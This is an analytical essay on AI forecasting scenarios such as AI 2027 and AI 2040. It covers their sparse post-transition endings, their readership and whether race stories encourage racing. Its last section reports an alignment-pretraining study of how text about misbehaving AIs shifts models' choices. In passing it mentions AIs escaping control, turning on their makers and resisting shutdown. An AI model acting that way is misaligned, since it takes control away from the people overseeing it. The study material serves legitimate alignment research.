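Kokotajlo had already stopped short of AGI in his 2021 scenario. In an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo says he "chickened out". He may have meant that he had nothing reliable to say about AGI, or only that he didn't want to look foolish. Four years later, he and his co-authors wrote a scenario that continued past AGI to human extinction.

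An uncertain ending is likely to be wrong, but it can still be detailed. *AI 2027* gives the committee's vote as 6–4, which can only be a guess. It could also have included a guess about whether Americans would still choose their government in 2031. Its writers found both answers plausible, but they could have covered both by adding a branch, as they had already done once.

### A world without a plot

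Stories need people who want something they can't easily get. The transition provides plenty of them, such as workers losing their jobs and officials who can't tell whether an AI is lying. If AIs then make everyone rich and prevent wars, a novelist may struggle to find conflicts to write about.

*Manna* fits this explanation well. Jacob loses his job and his home in the first half, and in the second half people mostly show him around. He asks whether someone could use the implants to enslave everybody. That threat would make a good plot, but Linda reassures him and the tour continues.

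A society can be settled without being peaceful or happy. Most ordinary novels take place in settled societies, and their characters still marry the wrong people and fight over money. Banks wrote a series about the Culture, often sending its agents to interfere in less comfortable places. Robinson thinks dystopias are more boring than utopias. The end of the transition removes only the conflict the story was about, so the writer has to find another.

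That takes effort, which may explain why some novels stop where they do. It doesn't explain the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which has plenty of plot after superintelligence arrives. The ending covers a treaty, an election and a coup, but never gives the amount of the basic income.

### Galaxies in a policy paper

A scenario that recommends a policy works only if officials take it seriously. An official who reads about auctions for galaxies may start to doubt the sensible chapters on inspecting data centres. So it may be wise to leave out the strangest parts, even if the writer believes them.

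On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the team kept space out of the main text of *AI 2040* because they worried that Washington policymakers would get "weirded out" by the choice of auction.

Similar worries affected a smaller part of the scenario. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post asked why Plan S, the full shutdown, didn't include making people more intelligent. One author replied that he had written the shorter scenarios in less detail and ended them without a definite outcome. He also doubted that enhancing intelligence was as important as some people think, and because the topic would "raise a lot of hackles", he would want to discuss it only if he thought it was important.

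The precaution didn't satisfy everyone. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader struggled to see who these scenarios are for. The reader wrote that politicians don't know or care what an acausal trade is (a deal between parties who can't communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other will do). The reader suspected that much of the piece was too "out there" to persuade them.

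*AI 2027* suggests that a strange ending needn't put readers off. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read it, including Vice President Vance, despite the engineered creatures at the end of one branch, though Vance may not have read that far.

A more serious objection is that fear of seeming strange only justifies leaving out strange details. Officials wouldn't find it odd to read about how voters could remove a world government or whether a basic income covers the rent, and they would probably ask about both.

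### Leaving it to wiser people

Another argument for a thin ending is that the people who live after the transition should decide what their world looks like. They and their AIs will probably know far more than today's writers. If the decision can wait until then, and waiting doesn't settle it by accident, today's writers have little reason to make it for them.

At least one *AI 2040* author takes this view of the problems in the epilogue, even though the team sketched answers to them. The reader who asked about enhancing intelligence also wanted to leave most such questions to "smarter and wiser future people", except those that affect decisions people have to make now. The reader compared settling them today to making an important, irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

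The philosopher Will MacAskill has developed this idea furthest. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines a viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". A society could aim for a viatopia without knowing what its final state should be, just as a teenager with no career in mind can still get a good education.

MacAskill contrasts this with *utopianism*, which means working out the ideal society and aiming for it, and *protopianism*, which means fixing the most urgent problems one at a time without any larger picture. He thinks utopians have a bad record, and that protopians won't know what to do when many huge problems arrive together. For example, they couldn't easily decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for safety.

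Some things would help a society whatever future it wanted. MacAskill's list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. He also wants people to be able to reflect on their values, and he wants better arguments to win over time. One version of this is the *long reflection*, a safe and stable period in which people work out what a good future would be. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) mentions another, a "grand bargain" that divides the universe's resources between different systems of values.

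This is a good reason to say little about the distant future, but a much weaker one for saying little about the society that has to decide on it. A long reflection might last for centuries, and in the meantime people would need incomes, courts and some way to replace their leaders. A writer who leaves the final goal open still has to describe that society, arguably in more detail, because so much depends on it. MacAskill hasn't done this yet. He calls his list provisional and leaves the concrete version to later essays.

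### Decisions that won't wait

Deferring a decision also works only if nobody makes it in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people need to work on other problems besides alignment before superintelligence arrives. For each problem, they ask whether it will arise before an aligned superintelligence can help, and whether the chance to solve it will disappear before then. The table applies their reasoning to six cases.

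| Problem | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs | Mostly | AIs may soon do far more of this than people can now |
| Governing nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late in the transition |
| Stopping people from using AI to seize power | No | They could succeed with weaker AIs, then control the superintelligence |
| Sharing power between countries | No | Once one side has won, it has little reason to share |
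| Dividing up space | Only if countries agree to hold off settling it | Whoever gets there first may keep it |
| Rights for AIs | Only partly | Early laws and habits may be hard to change |

The case for sharing power depends on nobody knowing who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning the race and controlling everything. A deal that guarantees it 20% of everything gives it the same share on average, without the risk. If the value of resources rises with the square root of the amount (a rule chosen for illustration), and controlling everything is worth 1, the guaranteed share is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20. The leading country might accept a similar deal while it could still lose, but once it had won, it would only be giving up resources by sharing.

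Governments might also have to decide quickly whether AIs can vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that "one AI instance, one vote" would hand power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. Starting from a single copy, an AI that doubled its numbers every day would outnumber humanity in 33 days, so a government that hadn't decided who could vote would have about a month to do so.

Precedents can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Diplomats might therefore settle some of the issues *AI 2040* puts in its epilogue without knowing that an intelligence explosion is possible.

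One way to keep decisions open is to give them an expiry date. Forethought quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. A writer can do the same in one sentence, by saying that a law expires in 2050 unless people renew it.

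### Agreeing only on the route

Co-authors who want different futures can still agree that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. They can all sign a scenario with a vague ending, but they would have to choose between their ideals to write a detailed one.

This is a guess about motives, but *AI 2040* does avoid that kind of choice. Alexander expects each country either to give its AIs its own values or to leave the matter to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle any conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining", an outcome that six people with quite different ideals could all endorse.

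Charbel Raphael, commenting on MacAskill's idea, hopes a whole society could do something similar. He suggests communities try out their own small utopias while sharing a general direction that motivates people "without dictating the destination". He admits that agreeing on the direction is the hard part, because shared values usually come from history rather than design, but he thinks the UN Charter shows it can be done.

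Disagreement between authors is probably not the main cause, since books by one person don't consistently have fuller endings. Brain describes daily life in detail, but Stross and Robinson, who also wrote alone, describe it only in part.

People seem to disagree at least as much about the route as about the end state. Soares admires the future in *AI 2040* but would prefer a full shutdown. The LessWrong post *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* puts the scenario between the 95th and 99th percentile of how well things might go, and objects only to the permanent inequality in the epilogue. People who all want to avoid extinction argue about whether to publish AI research, whether to limit chips and how long to wait.

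The choice of route also depends on values. Someone who cares most about people now dying of cancer may accept more risk for an earlier cure than someone who cares most about future generations. They could both agree to a plan to wait ten years, but only by compromising on the values they had hoped to leave out of it.

### Whether the upheaval is worth it

A thin ending makes it hard for readers to tell whether they should want the transition. Alexander argues that people can't regulate AI sensibly, or even react to events, unless they know what they are aiming for. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy roughly doubles every year even under the cautious plan in *AI 2040*. Anyone asked to live through that could reasonably want to know how they will benefit.

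From *AI 2040*, the insurance analyst whose pay fell from $150,000 to $60,000 could see that if she lost her job in 2033, a $25,000 dividend wouldn't replace even her lower salary, but that she would be far richer two years later if the forecast were right. She might not believe the numbers, but she could decide whether she would accept the deal if they were true. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a basic income, but she can't tell from it whether that income would pay her mortgage.

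Details also help when arguing with people who want to go faster. Alexander tells admirers of the investor Marc Andreessen that if he wants a cure for cancer by 2050, Plan A will provide one by 2035. Even if they dispute the date, they can see that a slowdown offers them something.

### When it is over

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AIs doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. None of the main works provides a similar test for when the transition has ended.

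A thin end state matters because the stories contain many emergency measures. In the slowdown ending, a small committee takes control of the most powerful AIs because there is no time for anything else. Without a test for when the emergency is over, the committee's members can always say that it isn't. *AI 2040* has a milestone, the handover of final authority to aligned AIs, but Alexander would then let those AIs take until 2100 to make superintelligence safe. If controls from the 2029 agreement lasted until then, they would have been in force for 71 years, and hardly anyone who remembered life without them would still be working, unless the scenario's medicine had stopped ageing.

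A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested having viatopia "all the way down", so that society only ever gives provisional answers about how people should live. This could be a settled arrangement in which people have a permanent right to change their minds, though it sounds like a transition that never ends. The five-yearly stocktake in Robinson's novel comes close to such an arrangement. Readers need to know whether a committee or treaty is meant to be temporary, and who can end it.

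### Values by default

If a writer doesn't say who owns space, readers will probably assume that it belongs to whoever gets there first. Forethought calls this rule "seizers keepers" and thinks it is reasonably likely to happen in reality, but very unlikely to be the best rule.

If a story doesn't mention AIs' rights, the AIs in it are property, as software is now. MacAskill expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights, so that the companies can go on owning them. He and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory farming, in which farmers breed enormous numbers of chickens to grow as fast as possible. A writer may think this treatment is fine, but readers can't argue with that view unless the writer states it.

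The epilogue to *AI 2040* shows how much easier criticism becomes once a writer describes a specific end state. Because the team wrote that people could sell their claims to galaxies, a critic could explain how this would make inequality permanent and suggest other rules. Forethought's paper on space governance develops the idea of conditions for sending out probes, which the *AI 2040* supplement mentions only in passing. The paper also raises the question of who would pay for shared needs, such as defence against aliens, if no government could tax distant galaxies. If the team had stopped at the handover to AIs, the critic and the researchers would not have had these proposals to work on.

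### The case for saying less

One objection to a detailed ending is that it would make readers too confident. Vivid details tend to make a story seem more likely, as Tversky and Kahneman found in their experiments. A reader who remembers a dividend of $1.6 million may forget that it depends on a treaty, a decade of successful research and an economy that keeps doubling.

Another reply is that a small group would be imposing its ideal on everybody else. MacAskill notes that many supposed utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look quite dystopian now, and he expects ours to look just as bad to our descendants. *Manna* may already be an example. One founding principle of the good society Brain described in 2003 is that the system logs every walk a resident takes, which many readers today would find more frightening than attractive.

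Both replies identify real dangers, but an ideal is dangerous mainly when someone enforces it. Later generations could see what was wrong with Plato's city because he had described it, and they would have learned little from a book that said only that the citizens flourished. Alexander suggests treating Plan A as a minimum that other proposals should beat, which is a sensible way to read any description of the later world.

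False confidence is harder to prevent, because readers may skip a note saying that the details are only illustrative. Two incompatible sketches of the same society might work better. If everyone received a dividend in one and shares in the AI companies in the other, readers would be less likely to mistake either for a prediction. But two sketches would take more space, and each would probably have less detail.

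The arguments for saying less are convincing when the subject is settling other galaxies, at least if people can agree to postpone it, but much less convincing for the first ten years after the transition, when people would still need to pay rent and might want a different government. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* covers the 2028 presidential election but doesn't say whether anyone expected another in 2032, which would have taken only one more sentence.

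## What the stories do to their readers

Far more people read *AI 2027* than most forecasts, and the Vice President of the United States was one of them. It is harder to find out whether it changed their minds or led anyone to act differently.

### Who read them

By the AI Futures Project's own count, almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, and 166,000 watched one of the interviews about it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast page for an earlier interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez says that over a million people read the scenario in that time. But many people who open a long web page don't finish it. If, for illustration, a quarter of the visitors did, about 250,000 people read the whole scenario, which is still a huge audience for a forecast with five research supplements.

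Lifland told AXRP that the attention the scenario received was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Journalists treated it as a cross between a forecast and a thriller. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls it essentially "rigorously researched science fiction". In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (May 2025), the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Kokotajlo when Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational. Lifland thinks the scenario's title made people focus on the year 2027 more than the team had expected.

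According to tportal, Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027* and that it all seriously worried him. By September 2026, he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life, according to *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian article based on a *New York Post* interview. He was much more concerned about the steady loss of privacy, and also mentioned economic inequality.

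In the same week, Vance told AI companies that if they were building Frankenstein's monster, they should stop instead of asking the government for regulation. He suspected them of using safety as a Trojan horse, according to Antena 3's *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă”*, which draws on the *Guardian*. Vance was at least taking the possibility of an AI takeover more seriously than President Trump, who had just called the idea a hoax. It's hard to see the influence of *AI 2027* in any of this. Vance may have found the scenario frightening and later decided it was wrong, or he may still worry about AI but distrust the companies more.

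*AI 2040* attracted attention in policy circles too. Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, discussed it with Kokotajlo on a podcast. In *Superintelligence soon*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) suggests that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one key premise plainly is, and he reacts roughly that way to the economics of *AI 2040*. His rule seems too strict, since the agreement on chips doesn't depend on fast economic growth, but it shows a risk of including so much detail, because readers who reject one number may dismiss the rest.

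Semafor's reviewer wondered whether the promise of prosperity would win more support for AI safety than fear had. Kokotajlo replied that the team was aiming for careful analysis and would probably annoy people with "clumsy framing". He hoped that others would turn the plan into something more inspiring. According to tportal, he also told the *Washington Post* that a president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then. If the scenario is meant to work that way, its readership in 2026 is a poor measure of whether it has succeeded.

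The Centre for Future Generations exchanged informal feedback with existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while preparing its own five scenarios. But Lifland told AXRP he was disappointed that people had written so few good alternative scenarios, especially given the size of *AI 2027*'s audience. Two sceptics agreed to bets with the team soon after publication. In one, Jan Kulveit wins $100 if *AI 2027* turns out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, and loses $800 otherwise.

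### Whether a story changes minds

Lifland said on AXRP that the team wrote *AI 2027* as a scenario partly because a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. He also thinks that people who enter AI safety because of *AI 2027* probably understand the danger more clearly than those who enter by other routes. These are his impressions as an author, and he mostly hears from people who cared enough to get in touch.

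Psychologists have tested stories on other subjects many times. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled the results of these experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis. They found that exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it, based on 37 results and 7,376 people. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure comes from only five results. A correlation of 0.17 is roughly what you would see if 58.5% of the people who read a story agreed with its message, compared with 41.5% of those who didn't.

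This shows that stories can persuade, but a plain argument might do just as well. Corinna Oschatz and Caroline Marker compared stories with other kinds of message in a 2020 meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time. Stories had a small advantage, both immediately and later. This gives Lifland's hunch some support, but many of the experiments were about health, where the story might be a patient's account of an illness, and a reader of *AI 2027* has to accept much stranger claims.

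Climate fiction is a closer comparison. For a 2018 paper, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson surveyed 161 American readers of 19 works of climate fiction. The readers were younger, more liberal and more worried about the climate than people who didn't read such books. Many said the books had made the danger more vivid, but most described unpleasant feelings, which Schneider-Mayerson thought might discourage them from acting. The survey can't show how much the books changed anyone, because people who already worry about the climate are more likely to read a novel about it.

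Schneider-Mayerson and several colleagues then published an experiment in 2020 in which they assigned some people to read climate stories and others to read something else. The climate stories had small positive effects on several beliefs and attitudes about global warming immediately after reading, but the researchers could no longer detect these effects a month later.

The effect of a short story read once for an experiment may fade faster than that of a scenario people discuss for months. *AI 2027* also claims to be a forecast, and its graphs and vivid details may persuade readers who would dismiss a novel. But its readers often chose it because they were already interested in AI, so there may have been fewer minds to change.

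Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with *AI 2027* or any of the other AI stories, so their effect on belief is unmeasured. Researchers could test it by giving one group the scenario, another a plain summary of its argument and a third an unrelated article, then asking everyone about their beliefs that day and again a month later. With about 130 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in Braddock and Dillard's study. To have the same chance of detecting an effect a third that size, they would need about 1,200 people per group, which a polling company could still recruit.

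### Do race stories encourage racing?

A story that warns against an AI race also presents the race as real. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, says that works like *AI 2027* are practically marketing for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which want people to believe that AGI is close so that they can raise enormous amounts of money. He thinks an outside group with a talent for science fiction helps them do this, and so strengthens the companies racing hardest.

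Marcus also thinks the scenario's ideas spread through Washington, and reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was annoyed when Kokotajlo's dates slipped. This suggests that Krishnan had noticed the dates, but doesn't show that he had based a policy on them. Marcus took the later dates as a sign that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably won't arrive this decade. By July 2026, however, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

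A government official who reads about the theft of Agent-2 could conclude that America needs better security and more chips. The hopeful ending may even be worse than the grim one in this respect, because America slows down briefly and still beats China. A reader who mainly wants to beat China might take that as a recommendation to race with slightly more care.

The AI Futures Project plainly doesn't intend this. *AI 2040* sums up the project's earlier scenario as a prediction that racing leads to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox another reason for the leading country to hold back. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks its AIs probably would under current conditions. He also argues that China's progress relies largely on America's, so China would slow down if America did. An official who accepts all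 this has no reason to race.

Readers can accept what the story says about the size of the prize without accepting what it says about losing control, though. Suppose an official values winning the race at 1, losing at 0 and an agreement to share power at 0.5, and thinks America has a 70% chance of winning. If a winner who loses control of its AIs gets nothing, racing is worth 0.7 times the chance of keeping control, which beats the agreement only if that chance is above about 71%. *AI 2027* could make this official less willing to race by lowering their estimate of the chance of keeping control. It could also make them more willing, if they concluded that the prize was bigger but that competent American engineers would manage the risk.

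An experiment could test this by giving people the race ending, the slowdown ending or neither to read, then asking whether they would support an agreement with China or more money for American AI. If readers of either ending favored racing more than those who read neither, that would support Marcus's argument. Ideally, some participants would be congressional staff or investors, whose reactions might differ from the public's.

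Showing that the scenario changed a real decision would be harder. It would take evidence such as a document in which officials cite it as a reason to speed up, or an investor's records showing that it affected how much they invested. Timing alone wouldn't be enough, just as the fall in share prices after the Citrini memo doesn't prove that the memo caused it. The companies were already competing before April 2025, and the readers of *AI 2027* had other writing about AI to draw on. The Star mentions *Situational Awareness*, a report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that was widely read in policy circles, and a long optimistic essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

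Recent events fit both sides. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate to slow the improvement of its models, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project would want. Antena 3 reports that critics suspected the companies of seeking rules that would keep out competitors. I think it is plausible that race stories encourage racing, especially among readers who doubt that AI could escape control, but there is no good public evidence of how often this happens.

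### Stories in the training data

Companies train AI models on internet text, which includes stories and forecasts about AI. Researchers can therefore test Robinson's worry that an AI might learn its plans from science fiction. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did so in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several models from scratch on different mixtures of text.

The models had 6.9 billion weights each, tiny by the standards of leading companies. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, along with unflattering mentions of characters such as HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus documents written by other AIs, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AIs that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs that behaved well.

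Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 situations. They had written training documents about 2,671 of these situations and kept back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would spread.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations in the added documents | Bad choices, situations kept back |
|---|---|---|
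| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Bad examples made the model behave somewhat worse, but only in situations like the ones it had read about. Good examples helped much more, and the improvement spread to the other situations. The 51% is close to the 50% that a model choosing at random would score, so the model may have become less sure how an AI should behave rather than learned to behave badly.

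After this first stage, companies train a model further to be helpful and safe before releasing it, and Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model made bad choices 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of behaviour it has already learned to recognise. But when they added the bad examples only late in the first stage, some of the harm remained after the later training.

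The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They could afford to train each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. The amount of added text was also very large. At about three-quarters of a word per token, the five billion tokens added in the main stage equal about 37,500 novels of 100,000 words each. Nearly all of that text was about how AIs behave, whereas a novel also has to describe its setting.

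The study uses *AI 2027* as a source of test questions, including one from the passage where Agent-4 decides whose goals to give its successor. The researchers didn't train one model with the scenario and another without it, so their results can't show that *AI 2027*, or any other named story, has made an AI behave worse.

One set of 5,219 fictional texts offered better role models. It included classics rewritten to add a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the short factual-sounding documents. That may be because the documents closely resembled the test questions, or because a story about a kind AI companion doesn't teach a small model what to do when someone is about to shut it down.

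The results give novelists little reason to stop writing about dangerous AIs. Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, and many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the first stage of training, most of the benefit remained, and average scores on tests of ability fell by about two percentage points. If this also works for much larger models, which nobody has shown yet, an AI company could counteract the frightening stories in its training data for a small fraction of the cost of training.
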